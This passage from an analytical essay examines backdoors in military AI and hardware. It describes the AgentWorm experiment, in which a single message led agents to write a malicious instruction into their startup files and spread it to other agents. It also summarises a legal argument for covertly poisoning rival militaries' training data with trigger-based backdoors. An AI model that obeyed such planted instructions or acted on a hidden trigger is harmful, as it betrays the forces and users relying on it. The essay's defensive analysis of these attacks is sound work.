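Different models can also pick up the same malicious instruction. Matsuoka describes AgentWorm, an experiment on OpenClaw, a widely used framework for running software agents. A single message could make an agent write a malicious instruction into its startup file, carry it out after a restart and pass it on to other agents. The whole sequence succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials across five language models.

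Matsuoka also works through an example of how such instructions might spread between two groups of agents, one networked and one more isolated. Before staff remove it, each compromised networked agent infects on average 0.75 others of its own kind and 0.40 isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent infects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 of its own kind. Within either group alone the outbreak would die out, because each agent infects fewer than one other. When the groups infect each other, the number of new cases grows in each round by a factor that settles at

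$$\frac{1.20+\sqrt{0.97}}{2}\approx1.092$$

so the outbreak expands by about 9 per cent a round. With isolated messaging and quicker removal, the factor in his example falls to 0.381 and the outbreak ends. He invented all these numbers to show the mechanism. For a headquarters that runs two suppliers' assistants as insurance, the point is practical: the insurance weakens if the assistants read each other's messages.

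### What it costs to limit the harm

An air force that buys its models from several suppliers pays two or three times for integration and testing, and part of the force flies with a model that it knows is not the best available. When the enemy changes its camouflage, every supplier has to produce a fix. Using more suppliers also puts more people in a position to plant a backdoor.

A fixed limit outside the model is cheaper, such as a simple circuit that blocks the release of a weapon inside a marked area, whatever the model's output. According to Matsuoka's analysis, one reliable gate of this kind blocks a destructive agent however the bad rule got in, whereas scanning releases and filtering prompts each leave other routes open. The limit has to be outside the model. In the AgentWorm tests, written warnings to the agents cut the attack's success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent, while temporary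 sandboxes, which kept the agents from altering their permanent files, cut it to zero.

Such limits are crude, though. A rule that bars strikes near the front to protect friendly troops also bars strikes on enemy tanks that have just broken through, and somebody has to redraw the restricted area as the front moves. These limits also don't help if a backdoor makes the AI refuse to act.

Staged updates delay improvements for part of the force. If an air force installs each new version in another quarter of its drones every two weeks, the last quarter gets it six weeks after the first. Those drones would fly without it for that time even if the update counters a new enemy jammer. The air force would find many ordinary faults during the delay, but a well-made wartime backdoor would stay dormant through all four stages. The mixture of versions protects the force only until the last drone gets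 the update. An air force could keep a fifth of its drones one version behind at all times, though they would be somewhat worse at finding targets. Neither measure helps if the backdoor has been in the base model from the start.

The same objection applies to restoring an earlier version after a failure. If the backdoor arrived with last month's update, the previous version should work, though without that update's improvements. If it arrived six years ago, every version in the archive may have it. Reloading is also slow. If 20 depot crews each need half an hour per drone, 1,000 drones take 25 hours, and the enemy presumably timed the failure to exploit a delay of about a day.

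Matsuoka warns that after rolling back a software agent's model, staff must also rebuild its memory and settings from trusted records and replace its credentials, or the restored system may pick up the bad rule again. Backups that the agent has permission to alter may already contain the rule, so he puts more trust in recovery copies that are offline and under separate control.

Keeping crews who can fight without AI is the only measure that works whether the model fails because of sabotage, an accident or excessive caution, provided that the manual controls bypass the model. It is also the most expensive. Suppose that 50 controllers each supervise 20 drones but can fly only one each by hand. If the model fails, 50 of the 1,000 drones can still attack. To keep 250 flying, the air force would need 200 more trained pilots with regular flying hours, and it bought the AI partly to avoid paying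 for them. The pilots would also need radio links that survive jamming. Most forces would probably keep only enough crews for the most urgent missions and accept that all others would stop.

### What the saboteur can't know

A wartime backdoor is hard to rely on for the same reasons it is hard to find. Even an insider who has tested the trigger on a spare copy can't rehearse against the actual force, with its current software, in a real war. Any test on the real drones might reveal the backdoor to their owner.

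The implant can also disappear without the saboteur learning of it. Suppose that each year updates have a 10 per cent chance of erasing it, and that the defenders have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. After six years, the chance that it is still there and still secret is

$$(0.90\times0.95)^6\approx0.39$$

If the trigger then works four times in five, the chance of success is about 31 per cent. No competent general would attack on those odds unless his forces could also win against working drones, in which case the backdoor is a bonus, though perhaps an inexpensive one.

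In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of rival militaries' AI. He describes backdoors that activate only under specific conditions as the ultimate goal. He claims that poisoning costs little, while finding and repairing the damage costs the victim a great deal. He adds that doubt alone could help, since an enemy that distrusts its targeting software may go back to slower human decisions. A covert poisoning operation would need a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress.

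Conti thinks the surest way to plant a backdoor is to recruit an engineer inside the enemy's programme, but he acknowledges that this is also the most difficult and dangerous way. If investigators find the backdoor, they may also find the engineer and whatever else he had access to. Conti also warns that the enemy may keep using a degraded system because it still destroys things, and that if a sabotaged weapon kills civilians, its owner can blame the country that tampered with it. He would therefore restrict triggers to clearly military situations, which gives the saboteur fewer triggers to choose from.

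His article offers no evidence that anyone has carried out such an operation, and it gives little attention to the danger that poison placed in public data could end up in the saboteur's own models or those of his allies.

### Documented: the pagers and radios of 2024

The closest real case to a wartime backdoor involved explosives rather than AI. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded after Israel sent them a signal. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed at least 39 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000, according to Straight Arrow News' *Iran's Guards ban communications devices after deadly attack on Hezbollah*.

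Two retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told CBS that the agency had begun selling booby-trapped walkie-talkies to Hezbollah about ten years earlier and added pagers in 2022 (Superville, 2024, *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work*). Mossad used shell companies, including one in Hungary, and worked with a Taiwanese pager maker that didn't know whom it was dealing with. By September 2024, Hezbollah members were carrying 5,000 of the pagers.

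Hezbollah started buying its pagers and walkie-talkies years apart, which would have looked like diversity of supply, but Mossad was behind both. The operation also lasted because no routine update replaced the explosives, whereas a routine update could replace a tampered model.

Mossad could rehearse only parts of the plan. It tried different amounts of explosive on dummies and tested ringtones to find one that would make people take the pager out quickly. It could not test 5,000 pagers in Hezbollah's hands, and it could not freely choose when to set them off. Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024) cites a former Israeli official who said the pagers were intended as the opening blow of an all-out war. Israel set them off early because its leaders feared Hezbollah was about to discover them. An American official called it "a use it or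 lose it moment". Israel then reportedly used the radios because an inquiry into the pagers would probably have exposed them, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2024).

The same pressure could apply to a backdoor in a drone model. If the air force announced that it had found something suspicious, a saboteur who still held a working trigger might use it that day, during a crisis that had not yet become a war. The air force would do better to investigate quietly and prepare its fallback before announcing anything.

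USIP's *Israeli Cyberattacks Cripple Hezbollah* reports that the attack seriously degraded Hezbollah's ability to communicate with its fighters while Israel was moving forces towards the Lebanese border. Heavy air strikes followed within days, and one of them killed the group's leader. It is hard to separate the sabotage's contribution to that outcome from everything else Israel did. One of the agents acknowledged that the sabotage could work only once.

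The sabotage of 5,000 Hezbollah pagers also disrupted forces in another country that had no such pagers. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who support Hezbollah, ordered all their members to stop using communication devices of any type, according to Dawn's *Iran's Guards ban communications devices after strike on Hezbollah, security officials say* (2024). They began inspecting every device, not only those used for communication, and examined the bank accounts and travel of middle-ranking and senior officers. Reuters' article of the same title adds that the Guards' 190,000 personnel were relying on encrypted messaging for the time being.

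Russian military hackers have timed sabotage to coincide with an attack. In October 2022, according to Small Wars Journal, the unit known as Sandworm tripped circuit breakers at Ukrainian substations during a mass missile strike, after months of studying the systems that controlled them. Unlike someone who plants a dormant backdoor, the hackers had recent access to the target and time to learn how it behaved.

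### Unconfirmed: the Syrian radars of 2007

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear site in north-eastern Syria, and a supposedly advanced Syrian radar gave no warning. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) reports that bloggers speculated that someone had built a hidden backdoor into the radar's commercial microchips and that a coded signal had then switched the radar off. No public evidence has confirmed this, and jamming or an intrusion into the radar network could also explain the lack of warning, so the hardware backdoor remains conjecture (Level D).

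Adee reports a second story that she could not confirm either. An anonymous American contractor told her that a European chip maker had built a remote kill switch into its processors, and that French defence companies had used them in military equipment. He said the French wanted to be able to disable their own equipment if it fell into hostile hands. Anyone else who learned the code could also use the switch.

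The Pentagon was already worried about tampering with military chips. In December 2007, DARPA released details of a three-year programme, Trust in Integrated Circuits, to detect it. DARPA gave three contractors four versions of a chip with hidden malicious circuits and asked them to find as many of the circuits as they could. Adee attributes the programme to the United States' wider loss of control over who made its components, at a time when a single F-35 fighter contained several hundred chips or more, and not to the Syrian rumour.

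### Alleged and denied: Nvidia's H20 chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American company Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. Nvidia had designed the H20, which trains and runs AI models, for the Chinese market, and the US government had just allowed sales to resume after a ban in April. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

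The regulator cited demands by American lawmakers as grounds for its suspicion, according to heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* identifies a proposed Chip Security Act and notes that Nvidia urged Washington to drop ideas for tracking or disabling chips. A proposal to add such a feature is not evidence that the H20 had one, and China has not publicly demonstrated a backdoor in the chip. This accusation is also Level D.

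In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers would exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. This is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it doesn't show whether one exists, because a company that had built one would also deny it.

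China still tightened its restrictions. In August 2025, it discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Nvidia replied that the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure", according to Business Day's *China warns local firms on Nvidia's H20 chips after backdoor claims* (2025). In September, the regulator told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip. By November, new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese chips, and those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025).

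Fear of sabotage may not have been the main reason. Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips* mentions a claim that Chinese officials discouraged H20 purchases because remarks by the American commerce secretary had insulted them. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that when China restricted a later chip, the H200, in January 2026, observers suggested it wanted to help its own chip makers or gain an advantage in trade talks. A government that already wants to favour domestic suppliers can benefit from an accusation of sabotage that nobody can disprove.

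Many Chinese companies still wanted the chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related products to China in the quarter to late October 2026, while about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

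### When doubt is enough

A military that gives up a sound system because it suspects a backdoor loses much of what it would have lost to a real one. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon also moved away from Anthropic's models following fears about how they might behave in future, though no backdoor had been found.

On the eve of a war, the decision might look like this. Score the first day from 0 to 100. The air force gets 100 if it relies on the drones and they work, 0 if it relies on them and they refuse, and 80 if it leaves them on the ground and fights with crewed aircraft. If *p* is the chance that the drones have a working backdoor, it should fly them only when

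$$100(1-p)>80,\quad\text{so}\quad p<0.2$$

Commanders would fly the drones at the assumed 5 per cent chance of a backdoor, but would ground all of them if a rumour raised their estimate above 20 per cent, even if nobody had tampered with the model. The enemy could try to start such a rumour with a forged document or a false defector. An open boast should be less convincing, because someone with a working backdoor has good reason to keep it secret.

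A practised fallback makes the force harder to frighten. Suppose that crews can take over quickly enough for a day of refusals to score 60 instead of 0. The air force should then fly the drones when

$$100(1-p)+60p>80,\quad\text{so}\quad p<0.5$$

and a rumour would have to persuade its commanders that a backdoor was more likely than not.
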